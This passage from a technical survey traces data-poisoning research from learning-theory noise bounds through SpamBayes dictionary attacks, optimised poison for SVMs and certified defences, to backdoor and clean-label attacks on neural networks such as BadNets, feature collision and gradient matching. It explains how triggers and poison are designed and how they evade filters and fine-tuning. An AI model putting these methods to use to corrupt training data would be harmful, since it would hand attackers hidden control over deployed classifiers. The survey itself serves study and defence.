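In both two-concept arguments, the learner loses because it must commit to one label for v. A randomised hypothesis can instead label v positive half the time. In the example with 100 false examples among 1,100, it then mislabels v half the time, so its error is 5% whichever concept is true. Kearns and Li remark that all their results also hold for randomised hypotheses, but this example shows that their limit does not hold for them.

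Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had already studied such hypotheses under malicious noise. As Blanc recounts, they proved that no learner can guarantee an error below

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta}{1-\eta},$$

but they could approach this figure only with more examples than there are possible inputs. With a realistic number, they got to 6/7 of the deterministic error instead of 1/2. Blanc closed the gap in 2026 with a learner that approaches the optimum using a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension.

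Blanc's learner looks for a hypothesis that would be good enough whichever rule in the class turned out to be the target, without trying to identify the false examples. For every rule c in the class, the hypothesis's expected number of mistakes on the training examples that fit c must be at most half the number of examples that do not fit c.

If c is the target, only the adversary's examples can fail to fit it, and they make up a share η of the data. The hypothesis's mistakes on honest examples are therefore at most η/2 of the training set. Honest examples make up a share 1 − η, so the hypothesis's error rate on them is at most half of η/(1 − η). In the two-concept example, each concept fails to fit 100 examples, and the coin-tossing hypothesis makes an expected 50 mistakes on the examples that fit that concept.

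To find such a hypothesis, the learner keeps a weighted mixture of rules and converts their vote on each input into a probability. It then searches for the rule that violates the condition most and gives that rule more weight. Each round needs one search for a rule with the fewest mistakes, so the method is efficient for any class where that search is efficient. The number of rounds is inversely proportional to how far the learner may fall short of the optimum.

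The same learner achieves an error of 3η/2 under nasty noise. The condition limits its mistakes on the surviving honest examples to η/2 of the sample, but the learner may also be wrong on every honest example that the adversary removed, which adds η. Blanc proved that no learner can do better without knowing the distribution of inputs, however much data it has.

A learner that knows the distribution can reduce its error to η, because it can detect when some kinds of input appear too often. A large enough sample of trustworthy unlabeled inputs can take the place of a full description of the distribution. Blanc gives no efficient version of this learner, even for classes where finding the rule with the fewest mistakes is easy.

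The table compares the lowest errors that learners can guarantee when the noise rate is 10%, given unlimited data and computing power.

| Type of corruption | Deterministic hypothesis | Randomised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flip at random | As low as desired | As low as desired |
| Malicious noise | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Adversary chooses which labels to flip | 20% | 10% |
| Nasty noise, input distribution unknown | 20% | 15% |
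| Nasty noise, input distribution known | 20% | 10% |

Tossing coins helps only when some single inputs, like v, have high probability. If every input is rare, a learner can toss the coin once for each input in advance and always give that answer. The lucky and unlucky guesses average out, so this deterministic hypothesis has nearly the same error as the randomised one. Blanc concludes that frequently repeated inputs are the only reason for the higher figures in the deterministic column.

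Randomisation also explains why the limit for malicious noise appears in two forms. Setting half of η/(1 − η) equal to ε and solving for the noise rate gives

$$\eta = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1+2\varepsilon}.$$

This is the randomised counterpart of ε/(1 + ε). For an error of 10%, the deterministic limit is 1/11, or 9.1%, and the randomised limit is 1/6, or 16.7%. To reach the higher limit, the adversary needs an input v that occurs with probability 20%. About 200 of every 1,000 honest examples will then contain v, and the adversary must add 200 false ones to match them.

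### Average error on ordinary inputs

All these figures are worst cases over the possible target concepts and, unless the learner knows the input distribution, over the possible distributions too. An attacker facing a particular model may find no input like v, which has two plausible labels and enough probability to matter. The guarantees, however, assume that the class of rules contains the target concept and that the sample is large relative to the VC dimension.

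The error in these results is always an average over ordinary inputs. Under malicious noise at a rate of 1%, a learner that chooses the rule with the fewest mistakes can keep its error to about 1%, given enough data. If it classifies 100,000 messages a day, it may get about 1,000 wrong, and the theorem does not rule out an adversary causing all of those errors to fall on one sender's messages. Protecting a single input that the adversary has chosen in advance requires different bounds, and a backdoor can leave the average error almost unchanged.

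## From spam filters to computed attacks on classifiers, 2004 to 2017

For almost twenty years after Valiant's paper, the adversary who supplies training examples was mainly a device for proving theorems. Spam filters made such an adversary a practical concern. By the early 2000s, many filters learned from a user's own mail which words indicated spam, and they kept retraining as new mail arrived, a good part of it written by spammers.

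### Filters that learn from the spammer's mail

In early 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the POPFile filter, told a conference at MIT how to find the words that would get a message past a particular person's filter. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding random words each time, and used the copies that got through to train an "evil" filter that helped him find the best words to add. The attack took thousands of messages because innocent-looking words differ from one user to the next. A spammer who cannot see the recipient's training data has to deduce those words from what the filter lets through, as the programmer Tim Peters explained in a post quoted in Becker's *spam classification breaker* (2004).

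This was evasion, since the attack worked on the victim's filter as it stood. But a filter that retrains on all incoming mail would also have learned from those 10,000 messages. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) built a taxonomy around this distinction. A "causative" attack influences training, while an "exploratory" one only probes the learner for information. The taxonomy also separates targeted from indiscriminate attacks, and integrity from availability. In the paper's main example, a network intrusion detector, an integrity attack gets an intrusion classified as normal, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless, perhaps to just one person or service.

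Barreno and colleagues warned that an adversary can gradually shift the decisions of a continually retrained system, and that the shift may be hard to notice. They suggested retesting the system on known intrusions after training, and penalising complicated rules so that individual examples have less influence. They called these defences speculative and noted that a learner that relies less on its data also adapts less well to real changes.

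### Poisoning SpamBayes

Many of the same researchers then attacked a real filter, SpamBayes, which users had downloaded more than 700,000 times. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described the work in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the most significant scores into a score for the whole message. It compares that score with two thresholds to label the message legitimate, unsure or spam.

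The attacker in these experiments can write the body of a message but not its headers, and the filter always trains on the attacker's messages as spam. They are spam, so the label is correct and this is a clean-label attack. The attacker fills the messages with words that legitimate senders use. After retraining, those words count against any legitimate message that contains them.

Adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the scores of the other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message containing it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every available word, a method called the dictionary attack. In a training set of about 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages (1%) containing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. An ordinary English dictionary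 did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

The figure of 1% understates the attacker's share of the data, because SpamBayes learns from words and other tokens, and the attack messages were so long. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, or about 86% of the total.

An attacker who wants to block one message needs only the words likely to appear in it. A contractor could send spam that mentions a competitor's name, products and staff, so that the filter hides the competitor's bid. Nelson and colleagues tested this focused attack on 20 randomly chosen messages. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. (The paper gives 300 as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 would be 6% of the 5,000-message inbox the paper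 describes.) With 100 attack messages and half of the words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

They also tried two defences. "Reject on negative impact" trains small filters with and without a given message and discards the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse on other mail. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple threshold caught every attack message without discarding any ordinary spam. This defence could not detect focused attacks, because they harm the classification of a message that has not yet arrived. The other defence reset the two thresholds after each training run. Legitimate mail was then never classified as spam, but nearly all the spam was classified as "unsure", even when the attacker sent only 1% of the messages.

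### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

Nelson and colleagues could find the best attack by reasoning about one word at a time. In most classifiers, each training example can affect all the model's parameters at once, so the attacker has to compute the poison. The problem has two levels:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p)$$

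Here $D_c$ is the clean training data, $D_p$ is the poison and θ stands for the model's parameters. On the inner level, the learner picks the parameters that minimise its loss, a numerical penalty for errors, on the clean and poisoned data together. On the outer level, the attacker picks the poison that maximises the resulting model's loss, $L_{\text{val}}$, on a separate set of clean examples.

The attacker could try many positions for a poisoned example and retrain the model each time, but a quicker method is to calculate which way to move the example. At the minimum of a smooth training loss, its slope is zero. If the poisoned example moves slightly, the parameters must shift so that the slope is zero again. For a small move Δx, this gives

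$$\Delta\hat\theta \approx -H^{-1} G\,\Delta x,$$

where H is the curvature of the training loss and G is how much the slope changes per unit of movement in the example. Take a learner that estimates the average of n numbers by minimising the sum of squared distances to them. The curvature is 2n, and raising one number by 1 changes the slope by −2, so the estimate rises by 1/n, as it should. Once the attacker knows how the parameters respond, ordinary calculus gives the effect on the clean examples.

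### One bad digit in a hundred

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) applied this approach to a popular classifier of the time. In its basic form, a support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary, and its training favors a wide margin on either side. The hinge loss used in training is zero for examples on the correct side and outside the margin. For other examples, the loss grows in proportion to their distance from the margin's edge on the correct side.

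The attack starts with a copy of a genuine example, gives it the wrong label, and moves it a small step in the direction that most increases the loss on clean examples. It then updates the classifier and takes another step, continuing until the loss stops rising. The loss can have several peaks, so the method may miss the highest one.

The experiments used pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs that Biggio and colleagues show in detail, adding one poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the image's label without changing its pixels did much less damage. As the attack progressed, a 7 labelled as a 1 came to look more like a 1. Over many runs, the error varied a lot, but its average rose steadily with the share of poisoned images.

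One poisoned image in 101 is about 1% of the training data. The malicious-noise bound of η/(1 − η), which would limit the error to about 1% for a learner that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes, does not apply here for two reasons. First, it requires a sample that is large relative to the VC dimension, but flat boundaries over 784 pixels have a VC dimension of 785, and there were only 100 honest training images. Second, a support vector machine minimises hinge loss rather than the number of mistakes, so one example far on the wrong side can outweigh many honest ones. Biggio and colleagues had to limit how far the poisoned example could move, because with a flat boundary the damage had no maximum.

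They assumed that the attacker knows the training data, an assumption they called generally unrealistic. They also acknowledged that the attacker may not control the labels, which for a spam filter come from its users. An attacker can use computed pixel values directly as an image, but to attack a spam filter they would have to write an actual email with the computed features.

### The attacker as a teacher

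Biggio's attacker just wants the model to be bad. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, consider one with a specific wrong model in mind, like a teacher with the wrong lesson. The attacker changes the original data $D_0$ into D so as to solve

$$\min_{D}\; R_A(\hat\theta_D) + E_A(D, D_0) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta_D = \arg\min_\theta\; O_L(D,\theta).$$

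The learner minimises $O_L$. $R_A$ measures how far the learned model is from the one the attacker wants, and $E_A$, the attacker's effort, measures how much the attacker has changed the data.

How the attacker measures effort can completely change the best attack. One example in the paper uses the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the 101 points falls by about 0.1 days a year, which indicates warming, and the attacker wants to make it flat. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack tilts the whole record slightly, changing no year by more than 5 days if the slope is exactly −0.1. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters only the final year, by about 172 days.

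Mei and Zhu suggest a defence based on such calculations, in which human analysts check the examples that an optimal attack would most likely change. An analyst would easily spot a year with 172 extra days of ice, but the tilted record would be much harder to catch because no single year stands out.

In the other experiments, the attacker changes the inputs and leaves the labels alone. One attack alters data on 1,600 wines so that alcohol content appears to be the only thing that matters for quality. On the paper's measure of effort, it scores 370, compared with 515 for a simpler method. Another attack makes a spam classifier ignore the word "credit" by raising the word's frequency in legitimate mail and lowering it in spam. It scores 232, compared with 390 for a simpler method. The attacker in these experiments can edit the whole training set, whereas a spammer can only add to it.

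The attacker must also know exactly what the learner minimises. In the wine experiment, this includes the setting that controls how heavily the support vector machine penalises errors. A wrong guess about the learner can keep the data from producing the intended model, as happened to the teacher who misjudged how strongly a learner shrinks its estimates. The method also requires a convex learning problem and data that the attacker can change by arbitrarily small amounts, which excludes flipping labels. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so every minimum is as low as any other. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) lists linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines among the learners for which the two-level problem is tractable.

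"Optimal" in the title of the 2015 paper is too strong for at least one of these attacks. Mei and Zhu wrote that the attacker's problem was also convex for support vector machines, but later told other researchers that this was wrong. Their method may therefore stop at an attack that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

### Removing outliers and bounding every attack

A defence that survives the attacks researchers have computed may still fail against a stronger attack. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) looked for a limit on the damage any attack could do. Their defender first removes outliers and then trains on the rest. A "sphere" filter discards an example if it is too far from the average of its class. A "slab" filter measures distance only along the line between the two class averages.

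On the line from 0 to 100, the ten honest negative examples average 25. A filter that discards negatives more than 30 away from that average would remove the attacker's three negatives at 61, 61.5 and 62, which moved the cut-off to 62.25. The attacker could still place negatives at up to 55, but no number of them could push the cut-off past 56.25.

For real datasets, Steinhardt and colleagues bound the damage by comparing two games. Let F be the set of examples that the filter accepts, and let the attacker add εn poisoned examples to n clean ones. If ℓ is the loss on a single example, then

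$$\max_{D_p \subseteq F}\,\min_\theta\, \tfrac{1}{n}L(\theta; D_c\cup D_p) \;\le\; \min_\theta\Big[\tfrac{1}{n}L(\theta; D_c) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big].$$

On the left-hand side, the attacker moves first and the learner then fits the poisoned data. On the right-hand side, the learner chooses its model first, which can only help the attacker. The right-hand side is much easier to calculate, because the attacker's best reply to a fixed model is to put all the poison at the accepted point where that model's loss is highest. Any fixed model gives a valid upper bound on the left-hand side.

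The algorithm repeatedly finds this worst point and adjusts the model to fit it better, which lowers the bound. The points it finds also form an actual attack. If the loss is convex, the gap between the damage from this attack and the upper bound shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

The bound on test loss is approximate. It assumes that the model does about as well on new data as on the clean training data, and that the filter keeps the clean examples that matter. Calculating it also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a tool for designing defences rather than a guarantee for a deployed system.

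They tested support vector machines on image and text datasets. MNIST-1-7 contains handwritten 1s and 7s, Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, and IMDB contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. In the table, an "ideal" filter uses the true class averages, and a "fitted" filter uses averages estimated from the poisoned data.

| Dataset | Filter | Poison added per 100 clean examples | Error before | Error after |
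|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | Ideal | 30 | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | Ideal | 30 | 1% | At most 4% |
| IMDB | Ideal | 3 | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Fitted | 30 | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | Fitted | 30 | 1% | 22% |

The figures of 4% come from the strongest attacks they tried. The certified limits were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish.

The ideal filter worked on MNIST-1-7 because the two classes are far apart compared with the spread within each, so an example that passes cannot do much harm. The IMDB data have 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and many are irrelevant to whether a review is positive. These irrelevant features leave a lot of room for unusual examples without moving the classes further apart. The best attack on IMDB may do more harm than the table suggests, because word counts have to be whole numbers and the researchers could only find a good attack by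 rounding.

The fitted filter fails because the poison also changes it. On the line, the three false negatives raise the negatives' average from 25 to 33.4. The false negatives are now less than 30 from the average, so they pass, while the filter removes the honest example at 2.5 because it is too far away. A single false negative at 61 would not have shifted the average enough to pass. On MNIST-1-7, the poison similarly moved a class average and rotated the slab. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets with no more than 5 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones.

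One way around this is to fit the filter on clean data that the attacker cannot tamper with, as *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes. But *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that trusted data can be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender with enough of it could train on that data alone.

### Why neural networks were different

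The training loss of a neural network is not convex but has many separate valleys, and the random starting point and the order of the examples can affect which one training ends up in. The formula for how the parameters respond to poison only describes small shifts within one valley. It also uses a matrix H with a row and a column for every parameter. That is manageable for a digit classifier with 785 parameters, but for a network with ten million, H would have 100 trillion entries.

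The 2017 bound fails for a related reason. It assumes the defender finds the model with the lowest total loss. Steinhardt and colleagues note that, without convexity, an attacker could try to trap training in a bad local minimum, where the loss may exceed the bound. Their algorithm might still be useful for generating attacks.

Outlier removal needs a useful measure of distance, though not convexity. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping (2020)* argues that malicious examples with similar representations can push a model's parameters in very different directions, so a poisoned example can look ordinary and still do damage. A neural network also learns its own representation of the inputs, so poison can change the distances a filter relies on. The Dogfish experiment avoided this problem by taking its 2,048 features from a neural network that had already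 been trained, so the poison could affect only the linear classifier on top.

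## Targeted and backdoor attacks on neural networks, 2017 to 2026

From 2017 on, most researchers who poisoned neural networks switched from availability attacks to targeted attacks and backdoors, which leave the model accurate enough on ordinary inputs to pass the developer's tests.

Neural networks suit such attacks because a large network has enough parameters to fit almost any labelling of its training data. It can therefore learn an exception for one image or one pattern and keep nearly all its other answers. An attacker who can choose labels can easily create such an exception. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) note in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that the attacker can add the target image with the wrong label, and a network that overfits will repeat that label later. Over the next few years, researchers studied how many of the attacker's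 powers they could take away before the attacks stopped working.

### A trigger tied to a label

A formula from Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, helps to explain why a model can learn to tie a trigger to the attacker's label without losing any accuracy. Let p(x) be how common an input x is among ordinary inputs and q(x) how common it is among triggered ones. Let c(x) be the probability of the attacker's label according to a clean model. If triggered examples make up a share η of the training set and the learner estimates probabilities perfectly, the poisoned model gives the attacker's label a probability of

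$$\frac{(1-\eta)\,p(x)\,c(x) + \eta\,q(x)}{(1-\eta)\,p(x) + \eta\,q(x)}.$$

On an ordinary input, q(x) is close to zero, so the formula reduces to c(x) and the poisoned model answers as a clean one would. The result is different for a triggered input that is a thousand times as likely among triggered inputs as among ordinary ones. Even if a clean model would never give that input the attacker's label, the poisoned model gives the label a probability of 91% when η is 1%.

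Under malicious noise, the adversary had to match every honest example at the disputed input v with a false one. A backdoor attacker uses a trigger to create a disputed input that honest suppliers almost never provide, so there are very few honest examples to match.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the attacker the most power. A user chooses an architecture, pays an outside company to train the network, and checks the result on images the company has not seen. The company is the attacker and may change anything about the training. An attacker could use two networks, one to classify the image and one to look for the trigger and override the answer. But the company can't add a second network to the user's architecture, so Gu and colleagues tested whether a single network could learn to do both.

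"BadNets" (2017) planted backdoors in neural networks, mostly by adding marked images with false labels to the training set, though the attack sometimes also required changing the training settings. A network trained on clean handwritten digits had an error of 0.50%. Another, trained to read every marked digit as the next one up, had an error of 0.48% on unmarked digits and gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of marked ones. The attack still worked when marked images made up 10% of the training set, though that is a lot of data for an outside supplier to control.

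In a second experiment, a small sticker on a stop sign made a network read it as a speed-limit sign 90% to 94% of the time, depending on which of three stickers was used. Average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a clean network. But with one of the stickers, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user might have noticed by checking each type of sign separately.

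Backdoor attacks also work on models simpler than deep networks. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, repeated the experiment on two linear classifiers and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They poisoned 5% to 20% of 8,000 small images, and the models gave the attacker's label to between 96.7% and 100% of triggered test images. On handwritten digits, the backdoor changed ordinary accuracy by at most 1.15 percentage points, while giving the same share of images random wrong labels lowered it by up to 7 points. A linear classifier can learn the backdoor because the trigger uses pixels that are dark in ordinary digits, so it can put a large weight on those pixels without changing its score for any unmarked image.

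### Fifty-seven photographs among 600,000

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a weaker attacker, who can only add a few labelled photographs to the training set of a face-recognition system. This attacker does not control training, knows nothing about the model or the honest training data, and wants the system to mistake someone else for a chosen person. They pictured an insider, or an intruder who had compromised one member of the data-collection team.

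The training data contained about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and a model trained on the clean data had an accuracy of 97.83%. In the simplest attack, the attacker adds five slightly noisy copies of one photograph, all labelled as the chosen person. In all ten trials, the trained network classified the photograph and new noisy copies of it as that person, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 97.5% and 97.85%.

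The attacker can instead use an accessory, such as a pair of glasses, as the trigger, so that anyone wearing it passes as the chosen person. With 57 poisoned images, about 0.01% of the total, this attack succeeded around 90% of the time. The attacker can also blend the glasses into the training images so faintly that people hardly notice them, then use them at full strength during the attack. For one pair of glasses, 57 images were again enough, but a different pair succeeded only 7% of the time with the same number. With 577 images, every pair tested succeeded more than 90% of the time.

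Results with real glasses were less consistent. Five volunteers posed for photographs at several angles. For two of them, 40 poisoned images were enough for a pair of sunglasses to trigger the backdoor in every photograph, but for the other three, even 200 were not enough.

Chen and colleagues also tried a second network, which other researchers had trained on clean faces, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data. One trigger now needed 1,154 images to reach a 93% success rate, while another needed 11 to reach nearly 100%. The attack therefore worked on a model the attacker knew nothing about, but the number of poisoned images it required was hard to predict.

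The share of 0.01% is so small partly because the training set includes so many people. It has an average of about 470 photographs per person, so 57 poisoned ones, all showing other people's faces, would make up 11% of the images under a typical name. Anyone who looked through those images would probably notice, and an attacker would need control of the labels to add them.

### Why a correct label can mislead

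An attacker who had to use correct labels could barely move the first learner's cut-off on the line from 0 to 100. Shafahi and colleagues got around this limit by exploiting the difference between what a person sees in an image and what a network computes from it.

A typical image classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries in the space of features. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a particular photograph of a fish as a dog. The attacker starts from a photograph of a dog and looks for the image x that minimises

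$$\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2.$$

Here f gives the network's features, t is the target photograph of the fish and b is the original photograph of the dog. The first term pulls the features of x towards those of the fish, the second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and β sets the balance between the two terms. This method is known as feature collision. A person sees a dog in x and labels it correctly. But the features of x nearly coincide with those of the fish, so a last layer that learns to label x as a dog will probably also classify the fish as a dog.

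Shafahi and colleagues tested this on transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network someone else trained and retrains part of it for a new task. They froze every layer except the last, which they trained on 900 images of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned image. They repeated the attack for each of 1,099 test images and succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

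The set-up partly explains the perfect score. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit them all, including the poisoned one. The attacker also knew the frozen layers exactly and had the target photograph, but not the victim's training data. A real attacker could plausibly know the frozen layers, because many developers start from the same few public networks.

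When Shafahi and colleagues let all the layers change, a single poisoned image no longer worked. Training changed the early layers so that the poisoned image's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target stayed where it was. To prevent this, they overlaid a faint copy of the target on many different images. With 50 of these in a training set of 50,000, the attack got target birds classified as dogs in about 60% of trials. It got airplanes classified as frogs in 53% of trials with random targets and 70% with targets that were already hardest for the network to classify. These networks still started from parameters the attacker knew, so the experiments were a form of fine-tuning rather than training from scratch.

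In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Chen Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied attacks on networks that the attacker does not know. An image whose features match the target's in one network may not match them in another. They therefore placed several poisoned images around the target in feature space, so that the target's features were a weighted average of theirs. Any flat boundary that puts all the poisoned images on one side must then put the target on that side too. This method, called convex polytope, tolerates larger differences between networks than matching the target's features with a single image does. The poisoned images must still surround the target in the victim network's feature space, so the attacker designs them on several networks at once.

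### Matching the gradient of a false label

Networks trained from scratch were harder to attack, because their features don't exist yet when the attacker designs the poison. The two-level calculation from the work on support vector machines would require the attacker to trace the effect of each pixel through the entire training run. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) approximated this calculation by simulating only a few training steps, on many networks at different stages of training. It was the first clean-label attack to succeed against networks trained from scratch. By a later estimate, designing the poison took as much computing as about 8,900 passes through the training data.

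Five months later, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, published a much cheaper method. At each step of training, the learner calculates the gradient of its loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. If the attacker could add the target image with a false label, its gradient would steer the network towards that label. The attacker can't do this, but can try to alter correctly labelled images so that their gradients add up to the same direction. Gradient matching does so by minimising

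$$1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|},$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient for the target with the false label and $g_p$ is the sum of the gradients for the poisoned images with their correct labels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the expression is zero when they point the same way.

A small training step of size α along $-g_p$ changes the target's loss under the false label by about $-\alpha\,(g_t \cdot g_p)$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, this loss falls, and the learner moves towards the attacker's goal just by fitting correctly labelled images. Geiping and colleagues proved that the loss keeps falling if the full training gradient stays aligned with $g_t$ and the steps are small enough. Their method cannot guarantee this alignment, because it matches the gradients for only one set of parameters, taken from a network already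 trained on clean data. But they found that the alignment stayed positive throughout training on the poisoned data, while on clean data it turned negative after the first phase.

In the main experiments, the attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its random starting point or the order of the images. The method requires the target image, a trained network and the images to be poisoned, but not the rest of the training data. In one scenario from the paper, an attacker wants a luggage scanner to pass a particular bag, and would need to know in advance roughly what image the scanner will produce.

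The main tests on small images used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The attacker altered 1% of them, changing no pixel by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Against ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 42.5% for *MetaPoison* and 1.25% for feature collision. Feature collision succeeded 52.5% of the time against a six-layer network when the attacker could make larger changes.

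Data augmentation, the common practice of randomly shifting, cropping and mirroring training images, also weakened gradient matching. It cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5% of trials. When the attacker simulated the same random changes while designing the poison, the rate rose to 91%.

Geiping and colleagues also poisoned ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, in less than four hours on graphics processors. They estimated that *MetaPoison* would have needed over 500 days. The attack reached 80% success against ResNet-18 with 0.05% of the images altered and no pixel changed by more than 8. The 80% figure comes from ten target images, each with a single trained network, so it is much less precise than the results on small images.

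To test the attack on a model they knew nothing about, researchers uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a classifier without revealing how. They ran the test five times with the same target image. Even with pixel changes of up to 32, the attacker's label was the top prediction in only one run, though it was among the top five in all of them.

### Old attacks under common conditions

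By 2020, published success rates were high but hard to compare. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020; conference version 2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues repeated four clean-label attacks, then changed the conditions one at a time. The attacks were feature collision, convex polytope and two backdoors. The "clean-label backdoor" first alters an image to make its true class hard for a network to recognise, then adds the trigger. The "hidden-trigger backdoor" gives an ordinary-looking image features close to those of an image containing the trigger, so the trigger never appears in the training data.

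Under conditions close to the original papers, the four attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time. Three of the four set-ups fine-tuned a network on data it had already seen during pretraining, which developers do not normally do in transfer learning. The original tests of feature collision and convex polytope also used neither data augmentation nor stochastic gradient descent, the most common training algorithm. In retests with both, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. Replacing an unusual architecture with ResNet-18 lowered the success rate of the hidden-trigger backdoor from 69% to 18%.

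Some of the supposedly "clean" images were visibly altered. In one example, feature collision had made a cat unrecognisable. When Schwarzschild and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 8, every attack became less effective. They also objected to comparing attacks by the percentage of data poisoned, because success at the same percentage can depend strongly on the size of the dataset.

They then set up a common test in which the attacker alters 1% of CIFAR-10, changing no pixel by more than 8, and the network is trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on this test. The table gives their results and those of the four older attacks, with 100 trials for each figure.

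| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Convex polytope | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Gradient matching, designed on one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Gradient matching, designed on six networks | 49% | 38% | 35% |

The older attacks failed almost completely, but feature collision and convex polytope were designed for fine-tuning, not for the setting tested here. Gradient matching answered the criticism, but its success rate on ResNet-18 was about half the 90% it had reached with larger pixel changes. Poison designed on ResNet-18 transferred well to MobileNet-V2 and poorly to VGG11. Designing the poison on six networks raised the VGG11 figure to 35%, but those six included two of each architecture in the table, so this result does not show transfer to an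 unknown architecture.

Much of this debate took place within one group. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland co-wrote the feature collision, convex polytope, *MetaPoison* and gradient matching papers, as well as the benchmark.

### Backdoors after retraining

The 2021 criticism does not apply to backdoors with false labels, which the benchmark left out. According to Wang and colleagues, recent backdoor attacks routinely exceed 99% success and reduce ordinary accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point. But they report that these success rates fall sharply, often to nearly zero, if the developer fine-tunes the finished model on clean data using methods designed to erase backdoors.

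Gu and colleagues had already tested a simpler kind of retraining in 2017. They took a network with a backdoor for American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish ones. The retrained network classified 74.9% of unmarked Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs marked with the trigger. The corresponding figures for a network that started without a backdoor were 72.7% and 70.2%, so the backdoor had survived in a weak form. When the attacker first multiplied by 20 the weights feeding the neurons that responded to the trigger, accuracy on marked signs fell to 45.1%. That step requires editing the model, which an attacker who only supplies data cannot do.

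Wang and colleagues propose an attack that makes a backdoor survive fine-tuning through the training data alone. In their formula, a backdoor is strong wherever triggered inputs greatly outnumber ordinary ones. Fine-tuning on clean data corrects the model mainly in regions where clean data are plentiful. Even an almost invisible trigger can leave an image's features in such a region, where fine-tuning will erase the backdoor. The attacker therefore estimates how ordinary and triggered inputs are distributed, then makes a different small change to each image to move its features to where ordinary images are scarce.

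On four image datasets, this attack succeeded more than 99% of the time before any defence was applied. After fine-tuning defences, its success rate was still 50 to 85 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier attacks. The attacker cannot interfere with the victim's training but chooses the labels, and needs clean images and a clean classifier to design the triggers. In the main experiments, that classifier had the same architecture as the victim's model or was a smaller version of it. All the defences predate the attack, so the results don't show how well it would work against a defence designed to stop it.

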